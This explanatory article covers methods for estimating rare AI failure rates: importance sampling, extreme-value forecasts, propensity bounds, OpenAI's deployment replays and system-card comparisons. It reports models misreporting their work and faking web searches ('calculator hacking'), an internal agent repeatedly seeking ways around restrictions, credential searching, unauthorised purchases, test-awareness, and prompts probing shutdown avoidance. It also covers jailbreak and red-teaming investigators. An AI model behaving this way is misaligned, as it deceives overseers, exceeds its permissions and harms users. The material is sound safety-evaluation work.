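For this model, the best test contains about 5% hard cases. It still needs more than a quarter as many runs as random sampling for the same precision, because a quarter of the failures occur among the ordinary requests and the testers don't know which ones. To reduce the number of runs further, they would need to predict which situations cause failures.

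### An early demonstration with simulated agents

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, built such a predictor for two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body, which started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell over.

The fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train a predictor of falls. The researchers used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. This works only if the fully trained agent still has trouble with the same kinds of starting pose.

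To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, picked the one the predictor rated riskiest and ran the agent on it. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled starting conditions using the square-root rule, with predicted failure probabilities in place of the true ones, and reweighted the results. The table gives the number of episodes each task needed. For finding a failure, this is the median over five agents. For estimating the rate, it is the number needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

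| Agent | Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving | Estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | Estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor reduces testing much less for estimating the failure rate than for finding a single failure, because a good estimate needs samples from every weak spot. If the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous poses as safe, the test will rarely include them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

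The method also helped the researchers choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank them. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen without it.

The researchers used a program to generate the tracks and poses, so they could easily draw as many as they liked from the true distribution. This gave them a big advantage over people testing a chatbot, who have no program that generates what users will ask it next year.

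### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer may have a test set that is drawn from the right distribution but is too small to reveal rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to predict what will happen over 100,000 queries, using a test of 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong.

A single answer to a query shows only whether the model failed that time. Jones and colleagues instead use the query's elicitation probability, $p(x)$ in the earlier formulas, which is the chance that an answer to it will show the behaviour in question. Two queries that both got a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in 50. The second is high enough to be a warning, but a single answer would probably not reveal it.

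The queries with the largest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. If 999 queries each have a probability of one in a million and one has a probability of 10%, that one accounts for 99% of the expected failures. A larger deployment is likely to include queries riskier than any in the test, so forecasting its failures requires estimating how the largest probability grows with the number of queries.

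Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. A test with 1,000 queries gives estimates of $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$, the thresholds for the top 1% and the top 0.1%. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and fit a straight line between the score and $\ln n$, using the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to larger $n$. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions the extremes of a distribution follow one of three shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel, the line is approximately straight.

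In practice, a straight line means that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose a test gives 0.01% for the top 1% of queries and 0.1% for the top 0.1%. As powers of ten, these are $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Number of queries | Share of queries at or above the threshold | Elicitation probability | Source |
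|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | $10^{-4}$ = 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $10^{-3}$ = 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | $10^{-2.25}$ ≈ 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | $10^{-1.69}$ ≈ 2.1% | forecast |

So in a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest query should get a harmful answer about 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. That last chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to get a harmful answer.

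### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote queries meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used small random parts of each substance's queries as the test and larger parts to represent deployment. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under many system prompts.

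The table shows average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
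| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts for the largest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. The typical forecast is therefore useful, but a developer can't easily tell whether theirs is one of the bad ones, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. The method underestimated the largest probability, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

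Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this takes only a single pass through the model. A real answer can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per query and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts were correct three quarters of the time about whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

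All of these results rest on the assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this by drawing both sets of queries from the same collection, so they tested only the extrapolation to larger numbers of queries. Jones and colleagues say that past queries or a small beta test could supply a suitable sample, but that attackers may adapt and people may use a model in new ways.

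The distribution of queries also determines what a forecast covers. The queries about dangerous substances were all attempts at misuse, so a forecast for 100,000 of them covers 100,000 attempts. That many attempts would occur in about ten billion queries of ordinary use if one real query in 100,000 is such an attempt, or in about 100 million if one in 1,000 is. A developer who wants to know when to expect the first failure therefore also needs to know how common these attempts are.

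### Harmful answers to a single query

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by sampling is expensive, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a cheaper way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made it work for open models. They alter the target's internal activity to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful one by

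$$\frac{\text{probability that the target writes it}}{\text{probability that the altered version writes it}}.$$

The weights here need no data about users, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, and testers with access to the model can compute both numbers. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but any errors the judge makes carry over into the estimates.

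Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to several small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

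A precise estimate of one query's risk is a poor guide to the risk of similar queries. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a slight change of wording raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. The failure rate in deployment therefore depends on how often people use each wording, as well as how often they ask about each subject.

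To predict the risk of new queries, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. They applied the formula for repeated attempts to the share of queries whose elicitation probability was above some threshold. The forecasts were accurate, but the split was random. Different wordings of the same request could therefore appear in both sets, which made the task easier than forecasting the risk of requests on new topics.

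### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied the reverse problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fixed the output, varied the input, and estimated how often a random input would make a small model choose one particular next word or word fragment. They picked outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once. They checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion runs.

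Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the rare output and then reweight them. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way if testers can compute the weights. That condition is hard to meet for an auditor like Petri's, because testers would need both the probability that the auditor writes a given scenario and the probability that the same scenario arises in use, and nobody can quantify the second.

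Their other approach estimates the probability of a failure without needing to find one. One version records the model's internal activity on $n$ random inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This yields $n^2$ synthetic records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate in the experiments, but it fails when inputs that trigger the output are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

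In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that searches often find no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so return an estimate of zero. Recombining records tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their own method usually scored best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method could score better because it overestimates. Someone checking for a catastrophe may reasonably prefer overestimates, unless they have to investigate every alarm. The evidence so far comes from models with at most four layers and outputs of a single word or fragment.

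A method published in September 2026 works on full answers from current commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a technique called splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. They applied it to answers that run on for at least 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which waste a lot of computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it went as follows:

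1. They drew 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, which were at least 878 tokens long.
2. They made small changes to those prompts to get a new set of 1,000, all with answers at least that long. The longest tenth now ran to at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the step and reached 8,118 tokens.
4. In the last set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

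The estimated probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335$, or about one in 3,000, from 3,700 runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

Eshra and colleagues say that their results are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. A random procedure assembled each prompt from 40 word fragments, based on how a small helper model represents them. Switching to another helper model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The results are still useful for comparing models on identical prompts, although the ranking might be different on prompts that people write.

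### What a propensity bound bounds

In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, introduced the propensity bound (PRBO). According to Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown's page for partner organisations, the PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria stated in ordinary language. Transluce used it to train AI investigators that write realistic prompts to elicit a given behaviour. With these investigators, Transluce found, among other things, open models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

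The bound solves a problem in training such an investigator. If the target almost never shows the behaviour, nearly every prompt scores zero and the investigator has nothing to learn from. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which uses the bound for the same purpose, a second model that shows the behaviour more readily writes a response $y$ to each prompt. The reward is a judge's score $S$ for that response, plus a correction for how likely the target is to write the same response.

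Let $p(y)$ be the target's probability of writing the response and $r(y)$ the second model's. A standard inequality, Jensen's, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\left[S(y)+\ln\frac{p(y)}{r(y)}\right] \le \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[e^{S(y)}\right].$$

The left side is the average reward. The right side depends only on the target's own responses and rises if they show the behaviour more often or more strongly.

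To simplify, suppose $S$ is 0 for a response that fully shows the behaviour and a large negative number for one that doesn't. Then $e^S$ is 1 or nearly 0, and the right side is roughly the logarithm of the target's failure rate on that prompt. If the second model always writes the same harmful response, and the target would write it once in 10,000 tries, the target must fail on that prompt at least that often. It may fail far more often, by writing other harmful responses.

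A low PRBO is therefore no evidence of safety. A high one shows that the target is prone to the behaviour on prompts written by an investigator that was trained to find prompts that elicit it. To get a lower bound on the deployment rate, testers have to multiply the target's minimum failure rate on a prompt by that prompt's share of real requests. If the target fails at least 10% of the time on a prompt that makes up one in a million requests, the deployment rate is at least one in ten million, a correct bound that may not be very useful.

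### How often hard situations arise

All of these methods need a defensible estimate of how often hard situations arise before they can produce a failure rate for deployment. Williams and colleagues get those frequencies directly from traffic by replaying recent conversations, but eventually failures become too rare to appear in the sample.

For a product already in use, testers can measure the shares separately. Hard situations are usually much more common than failures, so estimating their share takes a smaller sample. In the example at the start, 100,000 random conversations would contain about 100 hard cases, enough to put their share between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%. As with judges of rare failures, the main danger is false positives. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary conversations and nobody checked them, the estimated deployment rate would be 0.1% instead of 0.04%.

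Past traffic is a weaker guide for a new kind of product, such as an agent with tools that earlier models lacked. It is weaker still for attacks, because people pass on a jailbreak that works, and its share of use then grows.

Testers who can't justify a single estimate of the share of hard cases in use can still calculate which shares would push the failure rate above a given limit. In the example, the failure rate in deployment stays below 0.2% as long as hard cases make up less than about 0.6% of use. A developer may not know whether the true share is 0.05% or 0.2% but still have good reason to believe it is below 0.6%.

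## Comparing test results with behaviour after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can check whether the tests predicted its behaviour. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. They compared forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave with forecasts based on replays of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### How deployment simulation works

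The replay method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions and count the flagged replies. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
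5. After release, the same judge grades real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Because the sample is random, the forecast needs no reweighting. It covers only one new reply per conversation, but in early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI restricts, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts, lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge. The team graded about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from smaller samples. It left out business accounts, coding agents, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so the "deployment rate"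 covers only the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

Using one judge throughout makes the comparison fair but hides any errors that affect both samples. If the judge missed half the failures before release and half afterwards, the forecast would look perfect even though both rates would be half the true rate.

The team registered its forecasts publicly before GPT-5.4's release, so it could not adjust them to fit the results. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After looking, the researchers found a mistake in the forecasts from hard prompts, and correcting it made those forecasts more accurate. They also corrected a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2. The team therefore made the replay forecasts without knowing the real rates, but the final comparison includes corrections made after seeing them.

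### Turning hard-prompt scores into forecasts

The competing forecasts came from the challenging prompts in OpenAI's system cards, which cover nine of the 20 categories. To predict whether a failure would become more or less common, the researchers checked whether the new model failed on more or fewer of these prompts than the old one. To predict the rate itself, they fitted a line for each category,

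$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is the failure rate on the hard prompts and $q$ is the deployment rate. They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's score. Because zero has no logarithm, they added half a failure to each count.

If $\alpha$ is 1, a model that fails twice as often on the hard prompts should fail twice as often in use. For sexual content $\alpha$ is about −1, though the line is fitted to only three points, which is very few. GPT-5.1 had the highest failure rate of the three models on the hard prompts (6.6%) and the lowest in use (53 per 100,000 replies), while GPT-5.2 had the lowest on the hard prompts (3.9%) and the highest in use (89 per 100,000).

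The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. All columns except the first column of figures give failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failure rate on hard prompts | Forecast from hard prompts | Forecast from replay | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
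| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 both on the hard prompts about sexual content and in use. The hard prompts therefore predicted the direction of the change correctly, but the fitted line converted the higher failure rate on them into a forecast of fewer failures in use. That forecast was about half the real rate.

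In two categories, GPT-5.4 never failed on the hard prompts but did fail in use. A failure rate of zero, even on prompts chosen for their difficulty, therefore did not set an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

### Which forecasts were better

Across the three releases, both methods covered 13 cases in which the deployment rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven, slightly more than guessing would be expected to get.

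The replay's lead over the hard prompts comes from only two categories. Both methods were right in seven cases and wrong in one. Only the replay was right in the other five, which were extremism at all three releases and violent wrongdoing at two. No model failed on the hard extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Outside extremism, the hard prompts were right in seven of ten cases and the replay in nine. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method got seven of the nine directions right when small changes are included.

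The replay also gave closer rate estimates in six of the nine categories. To test whether chance could explain this advantage, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures they later counted. If neither method were better, the difference in scores in each category could equally well have gone the other way, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. The replay's average advantage was at least as large as the observed one in 24 of them, so $p = 24/512 \approx 0.047$.

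The evidence for this is weak. The $p$-value was 0.13 for the forecasts registered before release, 0.006 for the April forecasts and 0.047 after the corrections, and Williams and colleagues say that the last figure is not confirmatory. Sexual content, nonviolent wrongdoing and extremism account for about 97% of the advantage. In two of these categories, the hard prompts had stopped producing failures, and harder prompts might fix this.

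The replay did less well against a baseline that assumed GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Its predictions were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$). In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer in eight. That comparison favours the replay, because the baseline is wrong by at least that factor in every one of these categories, and nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much. But a developer who assumes no change gets no warning that a failure is about to become more common.

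Across all the releases, the replay's forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always much more common than others, and the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly with the real rates too.

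For GPT-5.4, the replay underestimated eight of the 11 categories of restricted content. A developer deciding whether to release a model should worry more about underestimates than overestimates.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. No existing set of hard prompts could have tested for it, because those prompts came from the failures of earlier models. When Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found the behaviour. This is only modest evidence that the audit would catch a failure they didn't already know about, because they knew about this one by then and it was relatively common.

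The audit found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, but one successful detection is hardly enough to establish that.

Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three.

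Such an error could mean that the replay didn't reproduce ChatGPT properly, or that people had started different conversations with the new model. To separate the two causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were now the same, most of any remaining difference had to come from the replay software or the tools, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

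The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's own, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But changes in conversations had a small effect over a few months of similar chat products, and a new tool could change people's requests much more.

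Real failure rates also change while a model is in use. In a typical category, the rate changed more from week to week under one model than it did between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI updates its system prompts. A forecast that is accurate one week can therefore be wrong the next. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent traffic, though they didn't do so in this experiment.

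Even a realistic replay misses failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says the method's limit in these experiments was about one failure in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, but this might still miss a failure that depends on a tool the old model never had.

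### Offline and online results in system cards

System cards sometimes report results from real users alongside results from hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes its offline tests as "closer to a 'worst case'". The test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns already contain undesired behaviour from past models. The figures from real users come from A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one.

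| Model and topic | Failure rate on hard prompts, old model to GPT-5.1 | Early result with real users |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 5.6% to 11.7% | slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 53.4% to 31.6% | slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 1.4% to 5.5% | worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 18.8% to 21.5% | better, high confidence |

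The hard-prompt and online results point in the same direction in two rows and in opposite directions in the other two. The only online result with high confidence contradicts the hard-prompt result. A model can plausibly get better at avoiding dependence in ordinary chats while becoming more likely to continue a conversation that has already gone wrong. Both results would then be correct, but the hard prompts would poorly predict how the model behaves with most users.

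Early online results also need caution. In the A/B test, GPT-5.1 Thinking seemed to do better than its predecessor on self-harm, but confidence in that result was low. In the larger samples that Williams and colleagues graded later, the two models had almost the same rate, 5.6 and 5.5 failures per 100,000 replies.

The GPT-5.5 Instant card reports another mismatch. In conversations with simulated users, the share of replies that broke the emotional-reliance policy rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, though the change was not statistically significant. Online tests showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The card does not explain the disparities, but OpenAI says it will investigate them.

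The difference could be due to chance or to simulated users behaving unlike real ones. The online test may also have been too small. If the failure rate were about 5 in 100,000, as it was for GPT-5.4 on mental health, detecting a doubling with 80% probability would take roughly 470,000 replies from each model. The card doesn't give the test's size, so it is hard to know how reassuring the result is.

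### Dividing a score by ten

The test of gender stereotypes in the GPT-5.5 Instant card measures how much more often the model gives a biased answer when the user's name suggests one gender rather than the other. OpenAI divided the score of about 0.101 by ten because it had chosen prompts "an order of magnitude more difficult" than ordinary traffic.

Dividing by ten means setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -\log 10$ for every model in the formula for hard-prompt forecasts. Williams and colleagues' data provide a rough check on whether any constant divisor could work. For GPT-5.4, the failure rate on hard prompts was about 60 times the deployment rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for graphic violence. No divisor would have worked for nonviolent wrongdoing and extremism, because the model had a nonzero failure rate in deployment despite never failing on the hard prompts.

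A divisor chosen for one category can also become outdated quickly. In the hate category, the failure rate on hard prompts was about 1,000 times the deployment rate for GPT-5 and about 120 times for GPT-5.2, released four months later. Using GPT-5's divisor for GPT-5.2 would have underestimated its deployment rate by a factor of almost nine.

These ratios concern forbidden content, and the ratio for gender bias may be smaller and vary less. But the card reports no measurement to support the factor of ten. If "an order of magnitude" could mean a factor of three to 30, the converted score could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.03, so reporting it as 0.0101 suggests far too much precision.

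Dividing every model's score by ten keeps their order and relative differences the same, so the models can still be compared. The division matters only when a reader takes 0.0101 as the level of bias in ordinary use. OpenAI could measure that level by replaying a random sample of conversations twice, changing only the name.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations.

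Most of the resulting estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the real rate, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But when Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, their predictions were right only 64% of the time.

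Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the judge raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

The estimates were much worse for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, since the average error across all misaligned behaviours was only a factor of 3.6. Poor estimates for agent-related behaviours are still unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

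WildChat also provides some evidence in favour of adversarial audits. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This agreement is striking because Petri's staged scenarios have little in common with these mostly brief chats.

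Newer models tended to do better on both measures, which would produce much of the agreement even if the measures were otherwise mostly unrelated. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common failures, such as overcompliance and made-up facts, instead of the rare, serious ones it was built to find. If so, an audit's average score could be a decent guide to ordinary quality but a poor one to whether a model would resist shutdown. The comparison doesn't show how often any model fails in its own deployment, because only OpenAI's models had real rates to check against.

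### From chat to agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because each step depends on files, networks and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original record of the work, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

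With this help, a judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% without it. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in its real work. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it is a weaker test than forecasting a new model's behaviour. The paper includes a forecast for GPT-5.5, which did worse in most categories, but no check of that forecast against GPT-5.5's real work.

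OpenAI used the method again for the replayed coding tasks on which GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Minor flags fell less, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. The average can therefore improve even when one behaviour gets worse.

Astra may also have recognised the simulation more often. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The improvement therefore isn't explained by awareness that appeared in the reasoning, though unstated awareness could still explain it.

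In the system card, OpenAI warns that these results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety outside it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter launch summary, repeats the main result but leaves out the warning. OpenAI's engineers probably give agents different permissions and work than a bank or hospital would. Neither document compares the forecast with customers' use.

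OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, able to work for hours, that failed during limited use by staff in new ways that existing tests had not caught. Earlier models tended to stop when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result.

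Replaying the earlier models' work might have missed this too. Each replay starts from a point the old model reached and covers only the new model's next turn. If the old model gave up at the first obstacle, the replays include few situations where an agent has already spent hours trying to get past one. The accuracy of the chat forecasts is therefore weak evidence about such agents, even if the simulated tools are perfect.

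OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial tests and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. This is some evidence that hard tests built from real incidents can guide training. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement and added the new monitoring before restoring access, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in behaviour the tests predicted.

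## How failure rates should be reported

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes simulated office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though each could be finished safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, 18.8% of the time, and Astra did so 3.4% of the time. When OpenAI added the instructions its agents get by default, which specify when the model should stop and ask for approval, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

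Sol therefore caused either five and a half times or a bit under three times as many unwanted outcomes as Astra, depending on the comparison. Customers who use the default instructions need the second figure, while researchers who want to know what the training achieved probably need the first. OpenAI gives both, but a newspaper that quotes only one has to say which comparison it comes from.

### What to publish with the number

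A reader needs eight pieces of information to interpret a failure rate:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How the testers found the scenarios, and which models they tried them on | Scenarios that survive a search for failures produce higher rates than the ones the testers dropped. |
| Who or what applied the pressure, with how many attempts and turns | A target can look safe against a weak attacker and unsafe against a strong or persistent one. |
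| The unit counted | The same runs give different percentages by message, conversation, attempt or scenario. |
| The number of scenarios and runs, with an interval | Zero failures in 20 runs is much weaker evidence than zero in 20,000, especially if the runs repeat a few scenarios. |
| The judge's true and false positive rates for each model | A judge that misreads one model's style can make two equally safe models look different. |
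| How often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and its failure rate with and without them | A model that recognises the test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. |
| Which safeguards were on | A rate for the bare model describes neither the product nor what the safeguards contribute. |
| The claim that the number supports, and what result would have counted against it | Showing that a failure can happen takes one good example, while a forecast needs the frequencies of real use. |

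Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations that cover about half of this list. They ask testers to define what they are measuring, to compare only quantities that are meaningful to compare, and to check that answering each "harmful" prompt would really break the rules. They also ask testers to report the judge's performance separately for each target model and, where relevant, each jailbreak method. If the judge's errors differ much between models, testers should correct for them. The recommendations apply to rates that people will compare, not to red teaming that only looks for examples of what can go wrong.

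Jailbreak studies rarely follow the advice on judges, although it is known to matter in some cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues (cited by Chouldechova and colleagues) found that two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Attack methods can also cause judging errors. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense characters to the prompt, which may make the target model write something that looks like compliance but contains no real help. If the judge counts such responses as harmful compliance, it overstates the attack's success rate.

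Testers could provide much of the missing information by publishing a file with one row per run, giving the scenario, the attempt number, the settings and the judge's verdict. Readers could then count failures by attempt or by scenario. For dangerous subjects, testers could leave out the text of the prompts and replies but still publish the verdicts.

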